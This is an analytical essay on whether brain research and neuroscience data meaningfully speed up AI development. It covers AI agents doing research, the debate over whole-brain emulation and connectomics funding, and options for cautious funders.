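Lewis and colleagues conclude that collecting new brain data makes sense only under narrow conditions. In a simplified example based on brain scans, with settings chosen to favour brain data, collecting it stops being worthwhile when one brain measurement costs 20 times as much as one label. Their model is linear, unlike brains or modern networks, so the exact numbers mean little, but the general pattern fits the finding that larger speech models gained less. A company training on trillions of words would probably save almost nothing by using brain data, while a robotics company with few examples might save a lot.

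One response is to use brain data only where good labels are scarce. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) suggests using brain signals to help models learn human preferences, and recordings of people thinking to help models reason. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, says this approach is largely unexplored for high-level abilities. He also points out that old recordings could become more valuable as neuroscientists learn to detect new signals in them. AI would probably help them do this faster.

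The supply of recordings may grow too. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) predicts that treating brain data as a general resource for training AI will encourage people to collect more of it. But if Lewis and colleagues are right that each additional recording adds less than the one before, a much larger supply needn't lead to a much larger gain.

### AI agents that read neuroscience

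Developers can't use most neuroscience findings directly, as they could a network or a recording. Somebody has to read the paper, see a possible algorithm in it, write the program and test it. Zador and colleagues blamed the slow transfer of ideas from neuroscience to AI partly on a shortage of people who could do all of this. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, might make up for the shortage.

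For example, an agent could read several hundred papers about replay during sleep and write 50 rules for choosing which memories to repeat. It could then train a small network with each rule and give the best few rules to a person. It wouldn't matter if some of the papers were wrong about the brain, as long as one of the rules worked.

AI companies' own figures suggest that agents already do a good deal of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. The company also reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems in May, but that figure matters less here because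 writing code is different from choosing what to investigate.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene.

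Agents did less well in an outside test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), which gave them unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Agents therefore seem much better at testing an idea than at carrying an open-ended project through to a sound conclusion. Testing ideas may be enough for spillovers if a person picks the part of neuroscience to search.

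Tests on small networks can mislead, though. The transformer's advantage over older networks apparently grew with scale, so an agent that tries every rule on a small network might discard the rule that would help most in a large one, or keep a rule whose advantage disappears. Finding out would still take a large training run, and agents don't make those cheap.

### What AI would have found anyway

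The same agents could search for better algorithms without reading any neuroscience. They could combine existing AI methods, change them at random or derive new ones mathematically, and test the results in the same way. In the experiments with brain data, researchers repeatedly found substitutes that did about as well as the brain data, such as a pixel rule, another language model or a record of hand movements. Jolicoeur-Martineau likewise improved HRM by removing its biological features.

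Agents would gain most from knowledge of the brain where trial and error is hardest. If small tests are unreliable and large ones cost millions of dollars, a company can try only a few ideas at full scale. Knowing that brains use a particular method to keep learning for decades would be a good reason to include that method among them.

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer:

yearly gain = findings × chance of translation × chance of adoption × months saved

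"Findings" are each year's discoveries that might be useful to AI. "Translation" means turning a finding into a working algorithm, and "adoption" means that a leading developer uses it. "Months saved" is how much sooner developers get the method than they would have without the brain research. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Findings | Translation | Adoption | Months saved | Yearly gain |
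|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI's help | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 month |
| With AI's help | 40 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 months |
| With AI's help, slower rediscovery | 40 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 months |

In the second row, AI tools have quadrupled the number of findings and made each one twice as likely to become an algorithm. Developers are less likely to adopt each algorithm, because brain-derived methods now compete with many that agents have invented. They still adopt 1.2 findings a year, up from one every four years. But the yearly gain falls, because agents would have found an equivalent method about two weeks later anyway. The gain would be larger than it was before AI's help only if agents would have needed more than about 25 days.

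People who agree about everything AI is doing for neuroscience can therefore still disagree about whether it increases spillovers. Counting new connectomes, recordings or agents can't settle the disagreement, because these affect the first three factors, while the last depends on how quickly AI research would have made the same advances without neuroscience.

The factors also depend on each other, contrary to the model's assumption. A finding is easiest to translate when it closely resembles something AI already uses, as the dopamine signal did, but such a finding saves little or no time. A learning rule unlike anything in AI could save years, though it would be harder to recognise and program.

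Even one such case in a hundred would more than double the yearly gain in the second row, from 0.6 to 1.3 months. If 99 of every 100 adopted findings save half a month and the other saves five years, the average saving is about 1.1 months.

Good control experiments give some idea of how much brain research adds. For the simulated arm, the right comparison is between brain activity and hand movements, because a roboticist who couldn't record a monkey's brain activity could still film its hand. Controls like this show whether a substitute exists, but not how long people would have taken to think of it.

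Continual learning is harder to judge, because nobody knows how long developers would take to solve it without drawing on brain research. A discovery about how the brain chooses which memories to replay could save them years if agents are still stuck on the problem in 2032, but it would save them no time if agents had already solved it in 2027 without using any biology.

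## What should funders and researchers conclude about brain research?

Funders have to choose which brain research to support before anyone knows how much of it will help AI. The choice concerns a small part of neuroscience. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo posted on LessWrong, the world spends about $30 billion a year on neuroscience, mostly on diseases, and probably only tens of millions of dollars on emulation. Even people who want emulation research to stop mostly welcome the rest of neuroscience.

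### Why partial success might be the worst outcome

One critic on LessWrong has set out a detailed case that emulation research does more harm than good. The critic has nothing against the finished product. An emulated person would start with human values, could improve their own mind, and might then protect everyone else from dangerous AI. The problem is what researchers would produce on the way:

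1. An emulation has many parts, such as the wiring, the behaviour of each type of cell, and slow changes inside cells over hours or days. Some are much harder to capture than others, so researchers will understand some of them years before the rest.
2. Emulators need nearly all the parts, because a copy without some of them might not think at all, or might not have humane values. AI developers need only a part that works, and can train an ordinary network to do the rest.
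3. The developers' system needn't be human-like, so it would lack the safety that made emulation attractive.
4. An emulation project therefore does harm until it is almost complete, and most projects will stall before then.

The critic thinks that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would be bad. Working in secret is unlikely to let advocates skip that range, because the project would need a large team for many years, and somebody would probably leak the results. Copying a brain without understanding it may not help either, because a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

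Another option is to leave the slow changes by which brains learn out of an emulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion of a plan to emulate people before 2040, mentions that the emulated person might not be able to form new memories. The plan's critic in the discussion thinks such a copy might behave correctly for roughly 30 seconds and would be about as useful as a language model.

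The second step is the weakest. HRM's makers borrowed a feature from the cortex, as the critic expects developers to do, but it added little. The critic accepts that AI has taken little from brains so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to offer anything worth taking. At least one company is ready to use what neuroscience finds. The critic points to Flourish, which has about $500 million in funding and where a neuroscientist has spoken of discovering the brain's "core algorithm". The funding makes it likely that somebody would quickly try out a promising result, though it doesn't show that such an algorithm exists.

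### Which part of the brain?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees with the critic about projects that aim to emulate a human. But he thinks funders should judge each project by what people could learn from it, and he is enthusiastic about some connectomics.

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) argues that the cortex and a few other regions run large, general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem produce innate drives, including social ones. It argues that researchers should understand the drives before the learning algorithms, because otherwise developers might build a powerful brain-like learner without knowing how to make it feel compassion.

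Connectomes would help with the drives much more than with the learning algorithm. A map of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned, and only indirectly how it learned. Neuroscientists have also published a great deal about the cortex, including a map of the wiring in one cubic millimetre. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes says researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, they would need centuries to finish.

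Byrnes also thinks developers can build general AI without knowing where human kindness comes from, so they probably won't find out unless somebody funds that research separately.

The critic replies that an emulation project would map the cortex too. The critic also starts out strongly suspicious of any promise of a lot of safety in return for slightly faster AI, because many people have made such promises, with bad results that funders failed to foresee. Byrnes would accept speeding up AI only for a large safety benefit, but he wouldn't rule it out entirely, because then people could publish almost no safety research. They also disagree about how long anyone can delay general AI. The critic thinks treaties and social pressure could delay it significantly, while Byrnes expects somebody to build it sooner or later and wants people to know how to make it safe by then.

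A more specific objection to Byrnes's view is that a map of the hypothalamus could make AI more capable as well as kinder if, as Marblestone argues, innate rewards help people learn efficiently.

Marblestone and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio nevertheless want to make such maps. In IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, they ask the US government for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals with different social instincts. The five are a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). AI researchers could search the maps for circuits that encourage cooperation and use what they find to design better rewards for AI. But the plan also includes looking for brain-inspired computing spin-offs, and the data would be open to everyone through a viewer that "any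 AI lab can query", so companies could learn anything from the maps that safety researchers could.

Funders have two reasons to support modelling neurons as well as scanning brains. A scan is not an emulation until somebody can model what it shows, and holding back modelling would raise the chance of the sudden jump to complex brains that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about. Some people still conclude that funders should support scanning and be wary of modelling, because a better model of a neuron might be useful in AI and a better microscope probably wouldn't be.

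### Will emulation come in time to help?

The 2026 memo gives a different reason not to fund emulation: it will come too late and cost too much to make AI safer. The memo predicts general AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and human emulation only afterwards. Even superintelligent AI would probably need about another year to produce a human emulation, because it would first have to work out how neurons change over time, then test the method on mice, and only then scan a person.

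The first emulations would also be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is that emulating one person would take 20,000 high-end graphics processors, at about $40,000 an hour. The emulated person might think up to five times as fast as a living one, so an hour's worth of human thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same processors could run well over a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

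Supporters usually answer that they want emulations because they would trust them, not because emulations would be cheap. The author also doubts that emulations would be trustworthy. Small chemical changes can alter a person's mood and judgement, so small errors in the model might produce somebody who is effectively drunk or insane. Researchers who want to study human values can learn about them more cheaply from living people and language models.

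The author then estimates how much an extra $100 million for emulation before general AI would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. The money would matter mainly if governments paused AI development worldwide and emulations arrived before the pause collapsed.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| How much sooner emulations would arrive | 0.3 months |
| Chance that they would beat the collapse only because of this | 0.3% |
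| Chance that there is a pause and emulations are useful | 1% |
| Reduction in risk if they arrive in time | 10 percentage points |

The 0.3% comes from a simple model. Suppose the pause has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month, and emulations take T months to build. The chance that arriving Δ months sooner makes the difference is then about:

Δ × h × e^(−hT)

This is small if the pause is very stable, because emulations will arrive in time anyway, and also if the pause is very fragile, because they will be late anyway. It is highest when h = 1/T. If T is 12 months and Δ is 0.3, the maximum is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The author lowers this to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be that favorable.

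Multiplying the last three rows gives 0.003 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so $100 million buys 0.03 basis points, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Returns diminish quickly, and the memo gives rates of 1.5 basis points per billion dollars for a $10 million grant and 0.05 for $1 billion.

The memo also estimates the spillover from the same $100 million. It attributes 3% of AI progress to neuroscience, and the money would add about 7% to a year's spending on relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two suggests that advanced AI would arrive 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days, sooner. The memo calls this negligible, but the benefit is also tiny. If an extra year to prepare for advanced AI lowers the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days does more harm than the $100 million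 does good. For a $10 million grant, the threshold is about 0.7 percentage points. Somebody who worries about spillovers would probably expect an extra year to lower the risk by more than either threshold.

None of these numbers is reliable. The author developed them with help from Claude, which wrote most of the appendix on spillovers. The 3% figure relies heavily on a list of past AI advances, so it is weak evidence of what better brain data might reveal. But the estimates show that when a grant's expected benefit is very small, even a very small spillover can determine whether the grant is worthwhile.

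### Can neuroscience make AI safer?

Neuroscientists might also make AI safer without emulating anyone. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) evaluate eight ways to do this. They start from the fact that people cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without taking lethal risks, understand what others mean and often cooperate. But people also fight wars and hold prejudices, so the researchers want to copy only selected properties of the brain.

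Mineault and colleagues sort the proposals partly by the safety problem they address. The problems are robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people intend) and assurance (checking that it does). For example, researchers might copy how animals see to improve robustness, or infer the brain's reward functions to improve specification. Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that don't drastically increase capabilities, and warn that some ways of copying the brain could increase risk.

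Most of the proposals could also improve AI capabilities. A vision system that still works in fog makes a car both safer and more capable. Mineault and colleagues hope that training AI on brain data will help it learn from few examples, one of the abilities developers most want. A detailed simulation of a brain would contain whatever makes the brain intelligent along with whatever makes it cooperative.

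Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a network, is probably the safest of the eight. Neuroscientists have studied what individual neurons respond to for decades, and their methods have already inspired ways to examine AI systems, according to Mineault and colleagues. Understanding a network can sometimes help an engineer improve it, but the methods don't in themselves provide a better way to train one.

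A project's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to its effects. Byrnes complains that people developing more powerful kinds of AI often describe their work as making AI more robust or controllable, and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it.

### What a reversal would change

If brain research now contributes little to AI, the objection to emulation research weakens, but so does the case for using neuroscience to make AI safer. Both the risk and the benefit depend on engineers turning a finding about the brain into an algorithm and developers adopting it. Anyone who expects a connectome to make AI more cooperative, but not to make it learn faster, has to explain why findings about cooperation would reach AI and findings about learning would not.

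Byrnes's distinction between drives and learning is one possible explanation. Another is that developers and their AI agents would soon find most useful learning methods anyway, while far fewer people are looking for the source of compassion. In the four-factor model of spillovers, a finding about learning would then save developers little time, but one about compassion could save safety researchers years. This argument for studying innate drives gets stronger as AI gets better at research, at least until agents start studying those drives too.

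Developers' incentives are a reason to doubt that they would use safety findings from brain research. They will need no persuasion to adopt a learning rule that halves their costs. But if a brain-like conscience made a model slower, or made it refuse profitable work, they might not use it unless a law required them to.

AI's influence on neuroscience should not reassure the critic much, because the critic's argument is about what future projects will discover. Machine learning also makes it easier to fill the gaps in a partial brain emulation with nonhuman parts, which is how the critic expects the harm to happen.

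AI gives supporters of emulation better tools, but not enough to justify confidence that emulation will overtake AI. In the 2023 discussion of his plan, davidad expected AI to speed up image processing first and the planning and upkeep of a huge microscope factory last. He estimated that scanning one human brain within ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, at a cost of roughly $120 billion. The discussion left open whether short AI timelines have made the worry about spillovers moot. If AI is that close, emulations will probably come too late as well.

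### What a cautious funder could do

Funders who are unsure who is right can still ask for more justification from some projects than from others. Work on innate drives, diseases or interpretability has a plausible benefit and would probably speed up AI only modestly. A project to find out how the cortex learns, or how the brain chooses which memories to replay, needs a much stronger justification. Before funding one, funders could ask AI researchers with no stake in the project whether they would use the result, and how soon they would expect to find something equivalent without it.

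The funder could also require a review before grantees publish findings about learning rules. The requirement should be narrow and agreed in advance. For example, it might apply only if a rule taken from the brain lets an artificial network reach the same performance with a tenth of the usual data. Nearly all neuroscience papers would be unaffected. In the few other cases, the laboratory could publish its biological evidence and hold back the working code, or show the result to safety researchers first.

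Even a narrow review would have drawbacks. Other laboratories couldn't properly check a result without the code, so mistakes would go uncorrected for longer. People who study dementia or learning disorders would lose access to a discovery about memory, and young scientists need publications to get jobs. The reviewers would have to know a lot about AI, and many people with that knowledge work for companies that would profit from the finding. The delay might also be short, because an AI agent could perhaps rewrite the missing code from a description of the biology.

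Restricting connectomes would do more harm and probably achieve less. Marblestone and Payne expect their maps to help researchers study autism, schizophrenia and depression, which may involve subtle differences in long-range wiring. A funder who accepts Byrnes's theory could release maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem first and maps of the cortex a few years later. But doctors need the cortex maps too, and so much data about the cortex is already public that the delay would withhold little from AI developers.

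Funders could also pay people to study whether anyone should be pursuing emulation at all. 80,000 Hours says in its profile that it knows of nobody working on that question full-time. A small team could study it for several years for much less than the price of one mouse connectome. 80,000 Hours also thinks that research on how to govern emulation could be important, but it isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good.
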